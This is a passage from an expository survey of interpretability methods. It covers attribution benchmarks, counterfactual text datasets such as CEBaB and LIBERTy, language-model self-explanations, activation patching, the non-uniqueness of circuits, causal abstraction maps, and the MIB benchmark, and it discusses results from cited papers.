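SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The classifiers had average accuracies between 80% and 100%, so poor training does not explain these results. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not others. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

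The image result has limited practical importance because each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a saliency map to predict what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter. The experiment does not show whether covering a whole highlighted region would change the prediction. The tabular result matters more because people do ask what would happen if one field on a credit application changed.

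### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To check whether a feature matters, their method tries n random values within a distance δ and reports that the feature matters if the output changes. It gives no false alarms when the feature has no effect. If the output can change by at most L per unit, the chance of catching a feature that can move the output by ε is

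1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the detection rate after n runs is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs detect 92% of such features. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs by the paper's estimate.

A rejected applicant usually can't run the lender's model. But the lender can run it with the change the applicant has in mind and report the result, which is more useful than an attribution that leaves the applicant to guess the result.

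### What a reader has to know already

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only some methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions about a wider range. It starts with all the models that a reader considers possible and that make the prediction being explained. An explanation is informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Many explanations fail to meet even this weak requirement unless the reader can assume that the model is fairly simple.

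| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | A function with limited slopes that also change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| An input with a different decision, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function that changes at a limited rate |

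Gradients fail because a tiny local change to the model's function can change the slope at one point without affecting predictions anywhere else. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients reliably show whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small input changes, but a reader who knows nothing about the model cannot tell how small the changes must be. The marginal version of SHAP can fail even for simple step functions if two features are always equal in the data, because it depends on inputs that never occur.

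A true nearest counterfactual is more useful because it implies that every closer input gets the original decision. However, the search methods people use in practice are not guaranteed to find it.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. Suppose the lender guarantees that one unit of savings never changes the score by more than 4. An applicant with a score of 12 then knows that they need at least one more unit of savings if nothing else changes.

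None of this knowledge necessarily applies to a retrained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Rankings that are faithful and complete can flip up to half the time.

### Predicting a language model's next answer

For language models, researchers often use another model as the reader in this test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini was given a smaller model's answer to the first question in each pair and predicted that model's answer to the second, once without an explanation and once with one. The table shows how much each type of explanation improved the predictions, across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

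| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The passage's most important sentence, by a version of SHAP | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most important words, by the same method | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Much of the largest gain is not specific to the model being explained. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. A summary of what a passage does and does not mention would help anyone answer questions about it. A gain in this test therefore reflects both information about the model and help with the task.

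*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less encouraging results when it tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five other models predict what the Qwen models would do on changed prompts. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

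*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompts that guided the models with rationales produced edits that looked more like human edits but were less likely to change the decision.

### Human edits to restaurant reviews

Concepts are harder to test than input fields because someone has to write the changed text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) hired people to edit restaurant reviews for *CEBaB*, expanding a set of 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts. Each edit changed what the review said about one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) and left the rest alone. One toy example praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Changing the description of the lobster from excellent to terrible lowers the rating from four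 stars to two.

For a model that predicts the star rating, the reference effect of an edit is the change in its output probabilities,

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

This effect adapts Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect to individual texts. An explanation method's error is the average distance between its estimate and this effect. The researchers used three distances, which compare the effect's direction, its size, and both together. The table gives the errors for a BERT model that predicts ratings of one to five stars.

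| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: use another real review with the wanted labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner: predict the output from the concept labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP: remove the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM: train a copy of the model that ignores the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
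| ConceptSHAP: Shapley values for concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The simple baseline was best on size and close to the best on direction. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than random guessing on direction. However, the baseline and S-Learner had information about which way the concept would change, while TCAV did not. TCAV's error is almost exactly 1, possibly because a method that gives the same answer whether the food gets better or worse has to be wrong about one of the two.

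The reference effects also depend on the people who wrote the edits. When two people made the same change to the same review, the resulting ratings usually differed by at most one star.

### Counterfactual texts from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with an SCM. Its equations generate the concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into a text using a persona and a template, which act as background terms. To make a counterfactual, the researchers hold every background term fixed, change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o chooses its words without randomness, so this is Pearl's three-step procedure.

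In one of the three datasets, for example, a program predicts from an interview with a nurse whether the nurse will experience violence at work. Gender affects which department a nurse works in, so in one pair of interviews, changing the nurse from a man to a woman also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care. The reference is therefore a total effect, whereas CEBaB's editors held the other concepts fixed. The other two datasets contain descriptions of symptoms and personal statements from job applicants. Together they provide about 3,200 pairs of texts.

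Toker and colleagues combine CEBaB's three distances into one average error. They also measure order-faithfulness, or how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes would raise a given output probability more. Random answers would be right about half the time. The table shows averages over five models, from a small DeBERTa classifier to GPT-4o, except for LEACE, which was suitable only for the open models and the symptom dataset.

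| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a classifier trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.44 and 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity (two versions) | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.65 and 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE: remove the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

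Matching looks for existing texts that resemble the original but have the new value of the concept, then compares the model's outputs on them with its output on the original. Even the best version was far from perfect. In the cases examined, every method missed at least one of the three most important concepts overall.

Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% in the job applications, so GPT-4o did not always express a concept clearly.

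### Counterfactual chains

LIBERTy requires a causal graph of how concepts produce a text. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, instead try to discover a graph of how a language model gets from a text to a prediction:

text → concepts that the model perceives → prediction

The language model first labels some texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the labels. It then records which labels each concept supports in each text. In a patient's description, for example, "headache" might support both migraine and sinusitis.

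The original texts cover few combinations of concepts, so the model rewrites them repeatedly. In each rewrite, it tries to strengthen or weaken the link between one concept and one label. The program accepts the rewrite only if the target changes as intended and no more than one or two other concepts change. After a failure, the model gets up to five more attempts. The model then rewrites the accepted text, and the process runs for 11 rounds. A causal discovery algorithm that allows loops then builds a graph from the results.

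Nobody knows the true graph of a model's reasoning, so the researchers tested whether a node's direct causes in their graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. On average, the direct causes predicted better for all three models and all three tasks. For the final prediction, the advantage ranged from 2 to 8 percentage points. With Gemini 2 Flash, for example, the direct causes predicted the model's diagnosis correctly 67% of the time, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets.

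This comparison favours the graph. It leaves out all other sets that contain every direct cause, which are the most likely to do as well or better, and it includes many small or irrelevant sets. It also tests only association, so a graph with some arrows reversed might pass, because a concept's effects can predict it as well as its causes can. The same language model also labels the concepts, writes the new texts and judges them, as Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would use the graph to predict the effects of new edits made by someone else. The choice of concepts, at least, has some outside support, because on LIBERTy's symptom texts the models recovered the symptoms that had generated the data.

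### Whether causal methods win

Methods with more causal machinery do not consistently do better on these tests. S-Learner and CausaLM are both designed to control for confounding between concepts, but on CEBaB S-Learner did well and CausaLM did poorly. One prompt in LIBERTy specified which concepts Gemini should hold fixed and which could change as a result of the edit. LIBERTy describes this as its best prompt, but a prompt that held every other concept fixed did better on average, with an error of 0.54 rather than 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 rather than 0.54.

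Matching, a standard technique in causal inference, did best on LIBERTy, but the benchmark gives it an advantage. Its candidate texts come from the same equations, templates and writer as the reference texts, while Gemini has to imitate all of these. The best version of matching also uses a DeBERTa classifier trained to predict the same label as the models being explained. This version's error was only 0.16 when explaining a DeBERTa classifier, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where matching on concepts had errors of 0.52 and 0.53.

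CEBaB has the opposite bias. In 2023, Gat and colleagues found that edits by language models beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute this result to the human-written reference texts, since people and language models both change as few words as possible. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on who or what wrote the reference texts.

Both benchmarks also define the right answer as the effect of a change to the input. This puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage, since it was designed to divide up credit for a model's accuracy, but the standard is reasonable for predicting what the model will do. Comparing the model's outputs on existing, unedited texts performed well on both benchmarks. Like the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, this approach relies on running the model on inputs that differ in the relevant way.

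## Whether the evidence about a network's internals singles out one explanation

Running a network on changed inputs can show whether an explanation predicts the network's outputs, but not how the network produces them. Researchers can also intervene on the internals, but several explanations of what the internals do may fit all the results.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose using Pearl's ladder to check that claims about a network's internals don't go beyond the evidence. Researchers would state the estimand, the interventions that could measure it, and the *equivalence class* (the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well).

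One of their examples is a probe that predicts with 92% accuracy whether a text is positive or negative, using activations from layer 12 of a language model. This evidence is associational and supports the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not that the model uses it there. Suppose a researcher then patches in activations from a negative review and the model's verdict changes from positive to negative. This is an intervention, and it supports the claim that those activations affect the verdict on the prompts tested. Calling them "the sentiment mechanism" would also imply that the model needs them and that nothing else in the network could do the same job, neither of which these experiments show.

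### Sufficient and necessary parts

Patching can test whether a part of a network is enough to produce an output or whether the output depends on it, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose the lender has three networks, each with two hidden units that equal savings (h1 = h2 = X2). The networks differ only in their final step, and all three give every applicant a score of 4·X2. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes only h1. The refused applicant has savings of 3 and the approved one has 5.

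| Final step | Refused applicant, h1 raised from 3 to 5 | Approved applicant, h1 lowered from 5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × h1 | 20, approved | 12, refused |
| 4 × the larger of h1 and h2 | 20, approved | 20, approved |
| 4 × the smaller of h1 and h2 | 12, refused | 12, refused |

For approval, h1 is sufficient but not necessary in the second network, and necessary but not sufficient in the third. Joshi and colleagues therefore support Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions. Even then, more than one part may pass, since h2 gives the same results as h1 in the second network.

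Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim and argue that ordinary patching cannot establish it without a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a single run of a network, because researchers already have the network's equations and can hold the prompt and any random seed fixed while changing one activation. The harder problem is deciding which replacement value represents the absence of the part being tested.

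*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much that decision can matter. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relies on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

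### How often claims go beyond the method

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of the ladder that each claim's wording implied with the level that its method could reach. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording stronger than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically because a paper used patching and then described its result as "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere.

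Claude Opus 4.5 annotated the claims for the main results under human oversight, and seven language models then classified the same claims again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim. The second figure was below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model.

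The result also depends on how readers interpret a few common words. "The circuit" may mean only the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims that depended only on such conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47%. They also counted "encodes" as a claim on the highest level, so if a paper used a probe and wrote that a model "encodes" sentiment, they scored the claim as two levels above its evidence. Yet their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe can support. The annotators also ignored hedges, scoring "may encode" the same as "encodes".

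Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could interpret the wording, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are wrong. Other groups had replicated the results of one paper whose language was overstated. The study is better evidence that the field lacks agreed terms than that its experiments are unreliable.

Even if a researcher words a claim carefully and makes it at the right level, the evidence can still fit several explanations.

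### Many explanations of one small network

The network that uses the larger of h1 and h2 has two equally good circuits (a circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour). One runs from savings to the score through h1, and the other through h2. If a researcher keeps either circuit and sets the other unit to zero, everyone with above-average savings gets the same score. Everyone with below-average savings gets 0 instead of a negative score, but the lender refuses them either way. Each circuit therefore reproduces every decision, so a researcher could not tell from any set of applications which one is "the" circuit.

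Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a real network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Several algorithms compute XOR through different intermediate steps. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case.

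The researchers searched in two directions. First, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and looked for logical steps that matched its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and used activation swaps to look for places in the network that might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

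When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

XOR may exaggerate the problem, because its two binary inputs allow only four cases in which to tell algorithms apart. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

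### Competing circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for a second one after finding the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with GPT-2 on a standard test in which a model completes sentences such as "After Ann and Bob had lunch, Bob gave the bill to" with the right name. Their search penalised connections that an earlier circuit had used. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either.

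Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three connections. After removing any one of these connections, they could still find other circuits that worked well, so none of the three was indispensable. They conclude that each circuit is a valid way for the network to do the task, but none is the only mechanism.

One of their own results complicates this conclusion. When they kept only the connections outside the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Yet those connections included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second circuit. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the second circuit may show what some of GPT-2's parts can do rather than what they normally do.

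Yavuz's second experiment left the rest of the network running. It was inspired by a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one where a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did.

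Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

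Causal abstraction seems to offer a stricter test, because an algorithm has to predict the result of each activation swap. The test also requires an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back after a swap. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as the map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes several assumptions that are often roughly true:

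- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- every layer has activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can recover the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and convert the result into activations that make the network give that output. The algorithm passes the test because of what the map computes.

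Experiments confirmed that such maps can be learned. Sutter and colleagues used the name test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm first determined the order in which the names appeared, then chose a name. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched the effects of swaps 100% of the time in models with random weights, which could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training.

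### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the largest model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only after full training.

An earlier version of the lender's network shows how a restriction can rule out an explanation. Its hidden units are h1 = X1 + X2 and h2 = X1 − X2, and its score is f = 2·h1 − 2·h2. Consider the odd hypothesis that it first computes the gap between savings and income, D = X2 − X1, and then adds income back:

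f = 4·(D + X1)

The rejected applicant has income 2 and savings 3, so the hidden units are 5 and −1. Someone with income 0 and savings 4 has a gap of 4. If we replace the applicant's gap with this one, the hypothesis predicts a score of 4·(4 + 2) = 24. Since h2 always equals −D, the obvious test is to set h2 to −4, but this gives 2·5 + 2·4 = 18, so the hypothesis fails. No other rotation would make it pass every test. However, a linear map that can also stretch and skew the activations can raise h1 by 3 while setting h2 to −4. The score is then 2·8 + 2·4 = 24, and the hypothesis passes this test and all others like it.

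Allowing only rotations therefore rules out the gap hypothesis but still allows the simpler hypothesis that the network computes savings. This restriction is hard to justify. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards linear maps, but that they cannot formally explain why. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly.

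*Parasite Features* (2026) finds the same trade-off as in the lender's network. Rotations failed to find meaningful representations on some harder tasks. Adding a more general linear step made the maps more powerful but also more likely to find false causal pathways, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Testing on new data

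A second reply is to test an explanation on inputs that were not used to find it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one that works on new inputs. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, so such a test can expose a map that has memorised its examples.

An explanation that fails on new data may have been wrong from the start, or the model may handle the new data differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with different numbers of people. Circuits found with one variant often failed on the other. A researcher can investigate the cause by finding a circuit for each variant and testing both circuits on both variants.

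New data also cannot separate explanations that agree on every input, like the two circuits in the lender's network.

### Accepting a class of explanations

If two circuits do the same thing, we may not need to choose between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers varied how common the tokens were and ran the search for circuits three times for each condition.

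The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but they worked about equally well on both. A core of connections found in most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches under the same condition also gave different circuits, so some of the differences came from the search itself. As a check, the researchers trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and their method correctly detected the difference.

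These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who searched for circuits with little in common. Ordinary searches may keep finding the same core even if the network could work without it.

For the lender's network, a good explanation would be that savings reach the score through h1 and h2, and that either path is enough for an approval. Unlike someone who knew only the circuit through h1, a developer who knew this would not expect removing h1 alone to change any decisions.

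This reply works less well for the XOR network, where the explanations describe different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist could accept any explanation that helps predict and control the network. They also compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different quantities but make the same predictions. But two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next, so a claim that they are equivalent should specify which interventions it covers.

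### Comparing the methods

Researchers need common tests to find out which methods get closest to a network's real structure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks: completing names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding variables.

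For circuits, it measures faithfulness,

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(network) − m(nothing)]

where m is the difference between the model's raw scores for two answers, and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced with its value from a different input. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the whole network. The benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes and combines their distances from 1, so lower results are better.

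Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and scored between 0 and 0.22. Patching every connection individually scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen 2.5, perhaps partly because it was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples.

A circuit may be only one of many faithful circuits. The benchmark therefore includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, to check whether a method ranks that circuit's connections highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the best score was 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, and patching each connection scored 0.28.

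The benchmark uses interchange intervention accuracy for variables. The table gives this accuracy as a percentage, averaged over layers, for two of the hypotheses the benchmark tests: that a model represents the position of the right answer in a science question, and that it "carries the one" when adding numbers.

| Variable and model | Distributed alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features |
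|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma 2 | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Carried one, Gemma 2 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 |

Distributed alignment search did best overall, partly because it learns its directions from the hypothesis under test. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. The low scores for addition could mean that the models don't carry the one, or that the methods were applied in the wrong place. Even if a score were high, a different algorithm might fit equally well.

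Later comparisons show that results depend on how researchers define and test a circuit. Makou and colleagues found that many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in a circuit, including those the search had rejected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five models and found that circuits made of whole components were similar across examples, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

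### What would settle the matter

Networks with known mechanisms offer the clearest test of a method. Researchers could build many of them, including some with duplicate pathways, and ask other teams to explain them without telling those teams the mechanisms. A good method would find the mechanism, identify any duplicates, and rule out algorithms that the network does not use. It should also find no mechanism in a network with random weights. A method that passes these tests might still fail on ordinary language models, whose mechanisms may be much messier.

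For an ordinary model, researchers could search for rival explanations as hard as they searched for the first, as Chen and colleagues did. They would then choose interventions for which the explanations predict different results, and fix each alignment map before running the interventions. In the lender's network, someone who favours the gap hypothesis would have to say in advance whether changing the gap also changes h1.

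If only one explanation survived testing, researchers would have good reason to treat it as the network's mechanism, at least for the kinds of input used. If several survived, researchers could compress or retrain the network and see which ones still predicted its behaviour. Explanations that kept making the same predictions after such changes would be interchangeable for most purposes, and researchers could use any differences between predictions to decide where to intervene next.
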